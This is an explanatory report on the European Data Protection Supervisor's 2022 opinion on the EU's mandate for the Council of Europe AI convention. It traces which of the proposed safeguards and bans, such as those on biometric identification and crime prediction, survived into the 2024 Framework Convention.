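# EDPS Opinion 20/2022 on the EU's mandate to negotiate the Council of Europe AI convention

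## What was the EDPS asked to comment on?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority that supervises data protection in the institutions of the European Union and advises them on new measures. On 13 October 2022 it issued *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision*, which concerns the EU's part in negotiating an international treaty on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was preparing the treaty, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted authority to negotiate it on the EU's behalf. The EDPS supported opening the talks but found that the Commission's draft instructions for the negotiator gave too little prominence to the people whom AI systems affect. It asked for stronger safeguards for those people, an explicit commitment to existing data protection law and bans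 on some uses of AI.

The advice covered the negotiating instructions, not the wording of the treaty. For an EDPS request to reach the treaty this way, the EU's governments had to include it in the mandate, and the negotiator then had to persuade the other negotiating countries to accept it.

### The institutions

The Council of Europe and the Council of the EU are different bodies with similar names. The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949, with 46 member countries. Its treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights is part of it. The Council of the EU is an EU institution in which one national minister sits for each member state. It has executive and legislative powers, according to Eurostat's *Glossary:European Council* (2021), and it decides whether the EU may open treaty talks.

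All 27 EU countries also belong to the Council of Europe, as that organisation explains in *Member States*, so more than half of its member governments were EU governments. This raised the question of whether they would speak for themselves or through the Commission.

Article 42(1) of Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for the EU's own institutions, requires the Commission to consult the EDPS after adopting a legislative proposal, or a recommendation to the Council of the EU about an international agreement, if the measure affects people's rights over their personal data. Better Regulation's *Article 42 Legislative consultation* contains the full text of Article 42(1). The EDPS has up to eight weeks to reply in writing. The Commission sent its request on 18 August 2022, and the EDPS replied on the last day of the eight weeks.

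This formal role at the start of treaty talks was fairly new. In a policy paper on its advisory work under the previous regulation, the EDPS (2014) had expected to be consulted only informally on a draft negotiating mandate, and formally once the talks had produced a result.

For measures of particular importance to data protection, the Commission may also consult the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The two bodies then write a joint opinion, as they did in June 2021 on the EU's own proposed AI law. The EDPS wrote its 2022 opinion alone but relied heavily on that joint opinion.

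Article 42 does not oblige anyone to follow the advice. The EDPS's published list of its powers under Article 58 of the same regulation separates enforcement from advice (EDPS, 2019). When an EU institution mishandles personal data, the EDPS can order it to comply, ban the processing or impose a fine. Its power to issue opinions carries no sanction. In the 2014 paper, the EDPS accepted that the EU legislator "remains free to make political choices" within the limits that fundamental rights set. The Commission and the Council of the EU had to request and receive the opinion on the treaty mandate, but they could then disregard it.

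### How the EU obtains a mandate for treaty talks

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, sets out the procedure, which begins when the Commission submits a recommendation to the Council of the EU. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), dated 18 August 2022 (the Recommendation), consisted of an explanatory memorandum, a draft decision of four short articles and an annex of negotiating directives.

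The Council of the EU then adopts a decision that authorises the talks and names the negotiator. The Council usually acts by qualified majority, so a single government cannot normally block the decision. The Commission proposed itself as negotiator.

Along with the decision, the Council of the EU may give the negotiator directives. The Commission drafted 24 of these as numbered aims, each completing the phrase "the Union should aim to achieve that". They commit the EU's negotiator to try to achieve the aims but do not bind the other countries in the negotiations.

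The Council of the EU may also appoint a special committee, which the negotiator must consult during the talks. The Commission left the committee's name blank for the governments to fill in. Czechia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed the working party on telecommunications and information society. The proposal appears in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a note of 7 October. Under this draft, the working party would meet before each negotiating session, and the Commission would report back to it afterwards.

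Once the talks end, the Council of the EU takes two more decisions, one to sign the agreement and one to conclude it, which binds the EU. The European Parliament must consent to the conclusion of agreements in fields where it legislates jointly with the Council of the EU, as it does for the AI Act. At the mandate stage, Parliament only has a right to be informed, so only the Commission and the national governments could act on the EDPS's advice in October 2022.

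Those governments were already rewriting the text. The Czech note contained two competing versions of the decision, for discussion in the working party on 13 October, the same day as the opinion. Both versions still had a blank where the reference to the opinion would go. The EDPS had commented on the Commission's August draft, and the opinion's paragraph references are to that draft. The Council of the EU adopted the final decision in November 2022.

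### Why the Commission claimed the talks for the EU

The Commission's claim depended on the AI Act, which was then only a proposal. The Commission had presented it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU were still negotiating it. The Act would sort AI systems by risk. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, require conformity checks for "high-risk" systems, require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deep fake, and place no further restrictions on the rest. It would cover public and private providers and users, but not systems for exclusively military purposes.

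Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the EU has exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement if doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Member states then cannot conclude the agreement on their own. The European Commission cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that an agreement may affect common rules when EU law already covers its field to a large extent. It listed existing EU law on products and services in which companies use AI, and on privacy, non-discrimination and fair trials. It also relied on case law that the test also covers foreseeable future EU law. This included the AI Act proposal, and the Commission found a "very significant overlap" between the proposal and the first draft of the treaty.

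According to the Commission, the planned AI Act would prevent member states from imposing further restrictions on AI systems unless the Act explicitly allowed them. The practical worry behind the legal argument was that if the 27 governments negotiated the convention separately, some might agree to treaty obligations that clashed with the Act.

The governments did not accept the claim in full. Both Czech versions authorised the Commission to negotiate only "as regards matters falling under the exclusive Union competence", a limit that was not in the Commission's draft. National security was the main difficulty. The first draft of the treaty excluded only AI for national defence, so it covered national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. One Czech version restated that principle and acknowledged that the subject of the talks might fall partly within national competence.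 The other required the negotiator to match the treaty's scope to that of the AI Act, which would have kept national security out of the treaty.

### The zero draft

The Council of Europe had been working towards a treaty since September 2019, when its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, set up an ad hoc committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That committee concluded in December 2021 that a legal instrument was necessary and should ban applications with "unacceptable" risk. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met in April 2022. On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers instructed the CAI to proceed quickly with a binding instrument that would also be open to countries outside the Council of Europe. The first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has the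 same date. It was a proposal by the CAI's chair, and no government had yet agreed to any of it.

The zero draft had 28 articles and covered the design, development and application of AI systems by public or private actors, except for national defence. It set out principles such as equality, privacy, accountability and safety, with extra requirements for the public sector. Article 7 gave procedural safeguards to "AI subjects", meaning any person or organisation whose rights or interests are affected by a decision that an AI system makes or substantially informs. They would be told that a system was involved, receive an explanation where appropriate and have a right to human review. Each Party (a state or the EU, once it has agreed to be bound) would also adopt a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the appendix meant to contain the model for this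 method read only "Under development". Parties had to allow for a moratorium or ban on systems with unacceptable risk, to be used only where no other measure could reduce the risk. Article 14 banned some practices outright: biometric identification, categorisation and emotion recognition by public authorities, certain forms of social scoring for access to essential services, and other uses by public authorities that are incompatible with the core values of democratic societies. Independent national supervisory authorities would oversee the risk assessments.

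### The draft negotiating directives

The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) divides the 24 directives into four groups: the conduct of the talks, general objectives, the substance of the treaty and how the treaty would function. The EDPS concentrated on ten of the directives.

| Directive | What the EU negotiator was to aim for |
|---|---|
| (5) and (11) | A treaty compatible with EU single market law and other areas of EU law, including general principles and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |
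| (6) and (12) | Compatibility with the proposed AI Act, allowing for changes during the legislative process |
| (13) | Freedom for Parties to grant wider protection than the treaty requires, and no weakening of the protection in EU law, including the independence of supervisory authorities where EU law demands it |
| (14) | A risk-based approach, with proportionate rules for public and private entities and no unnecessary burdens on them or on technological development |
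| (16) | Rules that avoid overlap with other international conventions, particularly on data protection, and add something to them |
| (17) | Compliance checks both in advance and afterwards, with a recognised role for standards, certification, independent third parties and supervisory authorities |
| (20) | Attention to the interest of law enforcement and judicial authorities in preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, including the confidentiality of investigations |
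| (21) | Effective supervision by competent authorities, and mechanisms for cooperation |

Directives (5) and (11), which open the general objectives and the section on substance, are nearly identical. In both, the Commission put single market law ahead of fundamental rights. That order suits the Commission's legal case, since much of its claim to negotiate rested on EU rules for products and services, but it fits less well with a treaty from a human rights organisation. The Commission also asked for a high level of human rights protection, together with innovation and legal certainty, in directive (7), and for compatibility with the European Convention on Human Rights and Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, in directive (9).

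Directives (6) and (12) tied the negotiator to the AI Act, whose final content was still unknown in 2022. They also made it awkward for the EU to seek anything stricter than the Act. If the Act was going to stop member states from adding their own restrictions, a treaty that banned more uses could have put those states in breach of either the Act or the treaty. Directive (13), by contrast, treated the treaty as a minimum that Parties could exceed. The Commission did not explain how the two aims fitted together.

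In other directives, the Commission asked for a treaty in line with the EU's trade commitments (10), room to test new AI systems under supervision (18), and special treatment of small and medium-sized companies (19). It also asked for a "disconnection clause" (22), which would let EU countries go on applying EU law among themselves in the areas the treaty covers, and for the EU's right to join as a Party (24). None of the 24 directives mentioned a ban on any use of AI or procedural rights for AI subjects, although the zero draft had articles on both.

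## What did the opinion recommend, and why?

The EDPS's *Opinion 20/2022* (2022) starts from the criticism that the Commission took a "market-centric approach" by putting single market law ahead of fundamental rights in the order of directives (5) and (11). The EDPS accepted that this matched the AI Act, which aims to create common rules for selling and using AI systems across the EU. But the Council of Europe has a much broader task. Its governments had told the CAI to base the treaty on the organisation's standards of human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

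The EDPS therefore recommended giving more prominence to the rights of the individuals and groups subject to AI systems. Directive (7) already called for "a high level of protection of human rights", a phrase the EDPS reused in its first numbered recommendation, so the EDPS was mainly asking for an existing aim to be given higher priority. The CAI's instructions also required a framework "conducive to innovation", which makes them more mixed than the criticism suggests.

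The EDPS also wanted to delete the word "including" from directives (5) and (11). The draft directives required the treaty to be compatible with "EU single market law and other areas of EU law, including" the EU's general principles and the rights in its Charter. This wording makes fundamental rights one example of "other areas of EU law". Deleting "including" would make them a separate requirement alongside ordinary legislation. That better reflects EU law, in which the Charter has the same legal value as the EU treaties and market legislation must comply with it. The practical effect would have been small, however, because single market law would still have come first in the sentence and the Charter bound the Commission in any case.

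### Data protection law and impact assessments

AI systems often use personal data to make decisions about people, so the EDPS wanted the treaty to respect EU data protection law in full. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and separate laws cover the police and the EU's own institutions. The draft mandate referred generally to Convention 108, but it had no directive on how the treaty would relate to data protection law. Directive (16), on avoiding overlap with other conventions, came closest, but a negotiator could have read it as a reason to keep data protection out of the treaty altogether. The EDPS found this directive unclear and asked for a new one making consistency with existing data protection law a precondition.

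This argument, like much of the opinion, came from *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, the EDPB and EDPS's advice on the AI Act proposal. The two bodies had warned that any inconsistency between the Act and the GDPR would create legal uncertainty and could put the right to data protection at risk.

The EDPS also suggested that the treaty include a method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, with "clear, concrete and objective criteria". The zero draft's appendix for such a method was still empty. The AI Act proposal placed the duty to assess risks on the provider, the organisation that puts a system on the market. The EDPB and EDPS had pointed out in 2021 that a provider cannot always foresee every use, and that the organisation using the system should make its own, more detailed assessment. In the 2022 opinion, the EDPS neither proposed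 any criteria nor said who should carry out the human rights assessment.

### Safeguards for the people affected

The EDPS welcomed the zero draft's concept of the "AI subject", giving as examples workers whose employers manage them with AI, loan applicants whose creditworthiness an AI system rates, and migrants and asylum seekers who encounter AI in border control. The AI Act proposal did not refer to such people. In 2021 the EDPB and the EDPS had called this a "blind spot" and urged legislators to add rights and remedies. By April 2022 the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act had proposed rights to complain about providers and users of AI systems and to take a supervisory authority to court.

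The EDPS asked for a negotiating directive on "minimum" procedural safeguards in the treaty. These would add to people's existing rights under EU and national law. The only safeguards it specified were requirements for transparency, explainability and auditability. The opinion was vaguer on safeguards than the zero draft, which already provided for notice, explanation and human review.

The EDPS did not define transparency, explainability or auditability either. Broadly, transparency means that people can find out that a system is in use and how it works. Explainability means that someone can give understandable reasons for a particular result, and auditability means that an outsider can check the system. To support these requirements, the EDPS cited two cases before the EU's Court of Justice on airline passenger data. The EDPB and EDPS had acknowledged in 2021 that transparency would be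 hard to achieve because many AI systems reach their results by purely quantitative methods, while people mostly reason about causes.

The EDPS also wanted directive (14), on the risk-based approach, to require the assessment and reduction of risks to groups and to society, because individual rights do not cover every harm. An AI system can affect people's rights without processing personal data, and some effects fall on groups, such as discrimination against a minority or pressure on people who express political opinions in public.

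### Law enforcement

The Commission asked the negotiator in directive (20) to consider the interests of police and judicial authorities, but not those of the people they investigate. The EDPS proposed an additional directive on balancing the public interest against the interests of AI subjects. Under this directive, the treaty would have to comply fully with the rights to privacy and data protection and with other rights at stake, notably the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial. The EDPS described these other rights as often "inextricably linked" to privacy and data protection, which helps explain why a data protection authority was commenting on criminal justice.

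The numbered version of this recommendation is broader. It adds the right to good administration and the principle of non-discrimination, and it does not mention law enforcement, so it could apply to any public use of AI.

The EDPB and EDPS had gone into more detail in 2021, when they objected that the AI Act proposal exempted systems for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime from its transparency obligation. They wanted stronger safeguards for systems that detect or prevent crime, because the presumption of innocence applies. Where secrecy was necessary, they wanted the authorities to register the system with a supervisor and give the supervisor information about it. The EDPS did not repeat these proposals for the treaty.

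### Design, conformity checks and standards

The EDPS asked for a negotiating directive promoting "data protection by design and by default" at every stage of an AI system's life. Developers would build data protection into the system from the start, and its default settings would protect people who never change them. The EDPB and EDPS had given a technical reason for this in 2021, saying that developers of self-learning systems must provide from the beginning for people's right to have their data corrected or deleted, whatever the system's architecture.

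Negotiating directive (17) covered compliance checks, certification and standards in general terms. The EDPS accepted that such directives cannot be too prescriptive but wanted this one to be more specific. Above all, it asked that an independent third party assess every high-risk AI system before the system goes on the market.

This departed from the European Commission's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), under which providers of high-risk systems would generally assess their own compliance, unless the system was related to a product or was intended for remote biometric identification. The Commission reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other kinds of AI risk, so outside assessment should be limited, at least at first. The EDPS instead saw the novelty of AI as a reason to require outside assessment. The EDPB and EDPS conceded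 in 2021 that even the GDPR does not require third-party assessment of high-risk data processing, but argued that the risks of AI were "yet to be fully understood". They did not address whether there would be enough qualified assessors.

The EDPS also wanted a new assessment whenever a high-risk system changes significantly, which the Commission had already included in the AI Act proposal. In a footnote, the EDPS added that a change in outside threats should count too. The 2021 examples were cyberattacks, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a system fail) and substantiated consumer complaints.

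The EDPS asked for clarity about what certification covers and what legal effect it has. A system could meet the AI Act's requirements and carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity, while a company used it in breach of data protection law. The EDPS had raised the same problem in August 2021 about AI systems that rate loan applicants. It had argued that applicants' rights might be at risk in practice if certification did not also cover data protection and consumer credit law.

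The EDPS saw a similar limit on technical standards. They can help to harmonise products and services, but their role is to specify how to meet obligations that legislators have already set. For example, a standard might describe how to test a system's robustness, but it should not determine which rights people have.

### Supervision

The EDPS wanted the treaty to give supervisory authorities adequate powers to investigate and enforce. They should be able to obtain any documents and data they need, and to demand access to databases, algorithms and source code, along with explanations of them. This went further than the 2021 advice from the EDPB and the EDPS, which called for ways to investigate full source code in specific settings such as public service decisions and critical infrastructure.

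Because AI is used in fields such as employment, finance, health care and the courts, the EDPS also called for structured cooperation between data protection authorities and the authorities for each sector. It asked for a separate directive on cross-border cooperation, since companies often develop AI in one country and deploy it in another. It did not repeat the 2021 demand that data protection authorities become the national supervisors for AI.

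### The six proposed bans

The EDPS "strongly" recommended only one change, adding a negotiating directive that says certain AI systems should be prohibited and gives an indicative list. The Commission had mentioned "unacceptable" risks in its explanatory memorandum but not in its directives. The EDPS named six kinds of system to prohibit, in addition to the "narrow prohibitions" in the AI Act proposal.

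| System the EDPS wanted to prohibit | Exceptions | Treatment in the AI Act proposal of April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring by public authorities, on their behalf or by private companies | None | Ban limited to scoring by or for public authorities |
| Biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, including recognition of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice or keystrokes | None ("in any context") | Ban limited to live identification for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
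| Sorting people from biometrics by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination that the Charter prohibits | None | Duty to notify the people exposed |
| Systems with no proven scientific validity, or in direct conflict with essential EU values, such as the polygraph | None | Polygraphs classed as high-risk |
| Law enforcement systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, or predict crimes from profiling, personality traits or past behaviour | None | High-risk |
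| Systems that infer emotions | Well-specified health or research uses, with safeguards and in line with data protection law | Duty to notify the people exposed |

The three exceptions for live identification were searching for victims of crime, including missing children; responding to certain threats to life or of a terrorist attack; and tracing suspects in serious crimes. The European Commission limited the last exception to offences punishable by at least three years in prison.

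All six bans come from the 2021 Joint Opinion of the EDPB and EDPS, in places almost word for word. The Joint Opinion also called for a ban on large-scale remote identification online, but the EDPS left that ban out in 2022 without explanation.

The two bodies had made their most detailed case against biometric identification in public places. To find a few people in an airport or station, a system has to process the data of everyone who passes through. No one had yet worked out how to inform all those people or let them exercise their rights. The loss of anonymity could deter people from protesting or meeting others. The Commission had limited its ban to live identification, but they argued that identifying protesters afterwards from recordings would have a similar deterrent effect. They also doubted that the exceptions would limit surveillance much, because there would almost always be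 enough suspects to justify leaving the system on.

They opposed crime prediction on grounds of human dignity. In their view, a system that classifies people by their expected future behaviour takes no account of their free will, and police and courts might come to defer to it. They argued less fully against the other systems, calling emotion recognition "highly undesirable" with little further explanation. The category of systems without proven scientific validity is also hard to apply, because neither opinion contains a test of validity or specifies who would decide.

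In 2022 the EDPS justified all six bans on the same legal grounds. It wrote that the practices would fail the requirements of necessity and proportionality or might even affect the essence of human dignity, and that the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights could therefore find them unacceptable. It cited no judgment against any of the six. The Joint Opinion had made the argument about necessity and proportionality only when discussing biometric and online identification.

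### Four main points and eleven recommendations

The EDPS summarised its advice in two ways that do not fully match. The executive summary has four main recommendations:

- more prominence for the safeguards and rights of people subject to AI systems;
- a specific directive on compliance with EU data protection law;
- a ban on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks;
- data protection by design and by default.

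The opinion ends with eleven numbered recommendations. Numbers 1, 7 and 8 correspond to the first, third and fourth points of the summary, but none matches the negotiating directive on data protection. Number 3 mentions the right to data protection when discussing the balance with the public interest, and number 8 concerns the design of systems. Neither would require the treaty to be consistent with existing data protection law.

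The omission looks like a drafting oversight, since the EDPS made the request in both the summary and the body of the opinion. But an official who checked the draft mandate against the numbered list would have missed one of the EDPS's four priorities. The human rights assessment method appears in neither list. The demand for access to algorithms and source code appears only in the body, while number 10 refers generally to "adequate investigatory and enforcement powers".

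### Could the treaty go further than the AI Act?

The EDPS supported directives (6) and (12), which required the treaty to be compatible with the AI Act, but it also wanted the treaty to ban systems that the proposed Act would have allowed. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the proposed Act would have stopped member states from adding their own restrictions. In particular, under the European Commission's proposal, member states should not create unjustified obstacles for high-risk systems that met the Act's requirements.

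Under the proposed AI Act, for example, a police tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend was classed as high-risk, so a provider could sell it throughout the EU once it had passed the conformity check. If the treaty banned such tools, a member state that joined the treaty would have to prohibit a product that the Act allowed onto its market.

The EDPS said the treaty should "complement" the Act by strengthening the rights of the people affected. This works well for procedural safeguards. The proposed Act contained almost none, so a treaty right to an explanation, for example, would have filled a gap without prohibiting anything the Act permitted. Mandatory third-party assessment is harder to describe as complementary, because the Commission had deliberately chosen self-assessment for most of the systems concerned. A ban goes further still, because it prohibits something the Act permitted.

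Some bans conflicted with the Act less than others. The European Commission left each member state free to allow none of the three exceptions for live biometric identification by police, so a state could have followed a treaty ban on that practice without breaching the Act. The EDPB and EDPS had also stressed in 2021, in agreement with the Commission, that a high-risk system is not automatically lawful to use and may still violate other laws. A treaty that banned certain uses of these systems, but not their sale, might therefore have been compatible with the Act, though the EDPS did not make this argument in 2022.

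Making the Act stricter could also have removed the conflict. Under both directives, the negotiator had to take account of changes to the Act, and some were already under way. In a compromise text of November 2021, the Council of the European Union had extended the ban on social scoring to private actors. As the negotiations on the Act entered their final stage, the EDPS issued another opinion confirming the bans it had sought in 2021, according to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Supervisor releases new opinion*. In October 2022, though, nobody knew which bans the final Act would contain, and the Commission would have had to ask other countries to accept prohibitions that the EU had not yet accepted itself.

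Even if the treaty had included the bans the EDPS proposed, they might have changed little inside the EU. For example, if the treaty had banned emotion recognition and the AI Act had not, EU governments could have cited the disconnection clause that the European Commission sought in directive (22) as a reason to follow the Act among themselves. The EDPS noted that the zero draft provided for such a clause but did not discuss how it would affect the proposed bans.

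Directive (13) treated the treaty as a minimum, but this covered only the case where a Party's law is stricter than the treaty. The bans the EDPS recommended raised the reverse case, a treaty stricter than EU law. The EDPS could have proposed adding to directives (6) and (12) that stronger protection in the treaty would count as compatible with the Act, but it suggested no change to either.

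## Which safeguards reached the mandate and the treaty?

### The mandate

The Council of the EU authorised the talks on 21 November 2022, less than six weeks after the opinion, in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). The decision's last recital mentions that the EDPS gave an opinion, but not what it recommended or whether the Council accepted any of it. The negotiating directives are in an addendum, document 14173/22 ADD 1, which is not part of the published decision and does not appear to be public, so the opinion's full influence on them cannot be traced.

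The governments finished examining the directives on 27 October, two weeks after the opinion, so they had time to take the advice into account. However, the cover note to the final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), attributes the last changes to written comments from national delegations and does not mention the EDPS.

The Czech presidency's draft of 7 October shows what the governments had changed before the opinion appeared. The Council of the European Union had added to directive (7) that the treaty should "ensure full consistency with respect for human rights", democracy and the rule of law, and to directive (9) that it should be based on the Council of Europe's standards in those fields. Both additions resemble the EDPS's first recommendation but predate it by six days. The draft also had six new directives, all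 on how the Commission would work with the governments during the talks. It had no directive on prohibited uses of AI, procedural safeguards or data protection by design, so any such directive must have been added later.

The final decision kept the limit from the Czech drafts, which let the Commission negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. In a statement of 16 November, reproduced in an addendum to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called this limit "legally incorrect". It argued that the authorisation should cover all the EU's powers, because the talks might move into areas where the EU shares competence with its member states. It also argued that the whole treaty might fall within exclusive competence, judging by the zero draft.

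The Commission's other main objection was to the legal basis. The governments had based the decision partly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the single market. The Commission thought nobody could determine the right legal basis until the treaty's content was known. The choice of Article 114 also gave the mandate the market emphasis that the EDPS had criticised.

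Besides advising on the mandate, the EDPS joined the EU's delegation to the talks, alongside the Commission and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and sent two sets of written comments, in April and August 2023.

### The safeguards compared

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The table compares the opinion with the zero draft and the final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024). Numbers in brackets are article numbers.

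| Safeguard | The opinion, October 2022 | Zero draft, June 2022 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural safeguards | A minimum set, mostly unspecified | Notice, explanation and a right to human review (7) | "Effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where a system "significantly impacts" human rights (15) |
| Remedies | No specific request | "Appropriate redress mechanisms" (5) | Effective remedies, information for contesting decisions and a way to complain (14) |
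| Transparency | Transparency, explainability and auditability | Transparency and auditability, "where appropriate" (5) | "Adequate transparency and oversight requirements" (8) |
| Data protection | Consistency with existing law; data protection by design | Data protection rules apply to AI systems (5) | Protection of privacy and personal data, including through applicable laws (11) |
| Risk assessment | A method with clear criteria; outside assessment of high-risk systems | A method with clear criteria, based on a shared model (11) | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, without a shared method (16) |
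| Bans | Six kinds of system | Three categories of practice, and the possibility of further bans (13, 14) | Each Party "shall assess the need" for a ban (16) |
| Cooperation | Between supervisory authorities across borders | Regular exchange of information between Parties (17) | Exchange of information between Parties, "as appropriate" (25) |
| Supervision | Adequate powers, including access to algorithms and source code | Independent authorities with enough money and trained staff (18) | Independent oversight with "necessary powers, expertise and resources" (26) |

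The treaty covers most of the subjects that the EDPS raised, but it leaves much of the content to each Party. Many of its articles require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the word "maintain" means that existing law can be enough. Measures can also be administrative action or non-binding guidance, and no provision is intended to create new human rights. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators meant.

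### Rights for the people affected

The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) replaced the zero draft's right to human review with a general duty to provide "effective procedural guarantees". The December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023) still recognised "the importance of human review", but the final Article 15 does not mention human review. The explanatory report mentions it only as an example of what effective guarantees should include.

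The Framework Convention also applies to fewer situations than the zero draft. It drops the draft's broad category of "AI subjects", and its procedural guarantees apply only where a system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". Each Party decides when a system reaches that threshold. A loan applicant, the example the EDPS gave, would only have needed an interest in the outcome to qualify under the zero draft. A government could now conclude that an ordinary loan refusal has no significant effect on human rights, although the explanatory report lists credit scoring among the uses that could lead to violations.

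In other respects, the treaty is stronger than the zero draft. Article 14 requires that people can complain to a competent authority, which the zero draft did not specify. The information they receive must be enough for them to contest a decision and, "where relevant and appropriate", the use of the system itself. The zero draft's safeguards were also weaker than they looked, because domestic law would have governed how people exercised them and states could have restricted them for reasons such as national security or crime prevention.

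But Article 14 requires parties to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required" by their international obligations, and consistently with their domestic legal systems. This requirement changes little for members of the Council of Europe, since the European Convention on Human Rights already requires an effective remedy. The main practical gain is the information, because without it a person may never learn that an AI system was involved.

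The zero draft gave everyone a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system rather than a human. Under Article 15 of the final treaty, each Party "shall seek to ensure" that people are told this, "as appropriate for the context". The explanatory report excludes law enforcement situations in which telling people would defeat the system's purpose. The EDPB and the EDPS had objected to a similar exemption in the AI Act proposal in 2021.

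Only one of the three requirements that the EDPS listed, transparency, is in Article 8. Auditability had been removed by July 2023. The explanatory report includes explainability but makes it subject to technical feasibility. It also allows Parties to weigh transparency against trade secrets, national security and other interests. Article 8 adds the identification of AI-generated content, which was in neither the zero draft nor the opinion.

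### Data protection, risk and supervision

Article 11 of the treaty requires measures to ensure that people's privacy rights and personal data "are protected, including through applicable domestic and international laws, standards and frameworks". The explanatory report mentions the GDPR and the updated Convention 108, but states that the article is not meant to require any particular regulation. Articles 21 and 22 preserve existing rights and allow wider protection, so the treaty meets the EDPS's minimum demand that it not weaken EU data protection law. But the treaty does not require countries with weaker laws to adopt the EU's standard.

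The treaty does not include data protection by design. The closest passage is in its explanatory report, which suggests that supervised test environments can encourage developers to consider privacy early.

The EDPS supported "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for risk assessment, which Article 11 of the Council of Europe's zero draft already included. Article 16 of the final treaty contains no criteria and no appendix. According to the explanatory report, the article should enable "the development of a methodology with concrete and objective criteria", but Parties can choose their own approach and limit assessments by companies to certain categories of system.

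Article 16 reflects some of the EDPS's other concerns. Parties must consider effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights, which covers part of what the EDPS meant by risks to society. They must also require testing before first use and after significant modification, but only "where appropriate". The EDPS had wanted outside assessment of every high-risk system, but according to the explanatory report, testing only "may include" giving independent auditors access.

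The provision on supervisors matches the opinion more closely. Article 26 requires oversight bodies to have the "necessary powers", whereas the zero draft mentioned only their independence, resources and staff. The article does not specify access to source code or any other investigative power. The Council of Europe explains that these bodies may be part of a government department as long as they are sufficiently distant from those they oversee, which is a looser form of independence than EU law requires of data protection authorities.

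The EDPS had asked for cooperation both within each country and across borders. The treaty requires different oversight bodies within a country to work together. Article 25 covers cross-border cooperation, but between the Parties rather than their supervisory authorities, and it mostly concerns sharing information. The Parties "are encouraged to strengthen" their cooperation on preventing harm. The article would give a data protection authority investigating a foreign AI company no new power to obtain help from its counterpart abroad.

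### How the red lines disappeared

Article 14 of the June 2022 zero draft listed banned practices. The list was shorter than the EDPS's and mostly limited to public authorities.

The list of named bans had probably been dropped by 6 January 2023, within three months of the opinion, when the CAI's chair issued the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). A summary of that draft, *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, describes only a right for states to impose a moratorium or ban where their own authorities consider it appropriate and necessary, though the summary may be incomplete. The revised draft's preamble also omits the zero draft's examples of harmful practices, which included unrestricted mass surveillance and electoral interference.

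They were gone by July 2023. Article 15 of the Council of Europe's July draft required each Party to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The December 2023 draft kept this wording in square brackets, which meant that the negotiators had not yet agreed on it.

The final version is weaker still, because it no longer requires Parties to create a mechanism for imposing bans. Under Article 16(4), each Party "shall assess the need" for a ban, a moratorium or some other measure on certain uses of AI, "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report confirms that each Party decides which uses are incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or a milder measure, so a Party that considers no use incompatible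 could comply without banning anything. The report adds that governments should consider bans only for unacceptable risks, and should review them so that they can lift them if the risk falls.

The final treaty names harmful practices only in its preamble, where the signatories oppose the use of AI "for repressive purposes in violation of international human rights law", including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship. This passage creates no obligation, and it covers conduct that international law already forbids.

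### The EDPS's objection and the case for flexibility

The CAI held its last plenary meeting from 11 to 14 March 2024. On the first day, the EDPS (2024) warned in a public statement that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity". The statement was unusual because the EDPS belonged to one of the negotiating delegations.

The EDPS warned that the draft's provisions were so general and "largely declarative" that countries would inevitably apply them differently, which would undermine legal certainty and the value of having a treaty. It was also "deeply concerned" that there were no red lines, as neither the treaty nor the explanatory report gave clear criteria for prohibited uses, or even examples. It pointed out that red lines had received very broad support in the ad hoc committee that prepared the ground for the treaty.

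The statement probably came too late to have much effect. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024), the version for the member governments' representatives, is dated 15 March, the day after the plenary ended. The text adopted in May contains no red lines.

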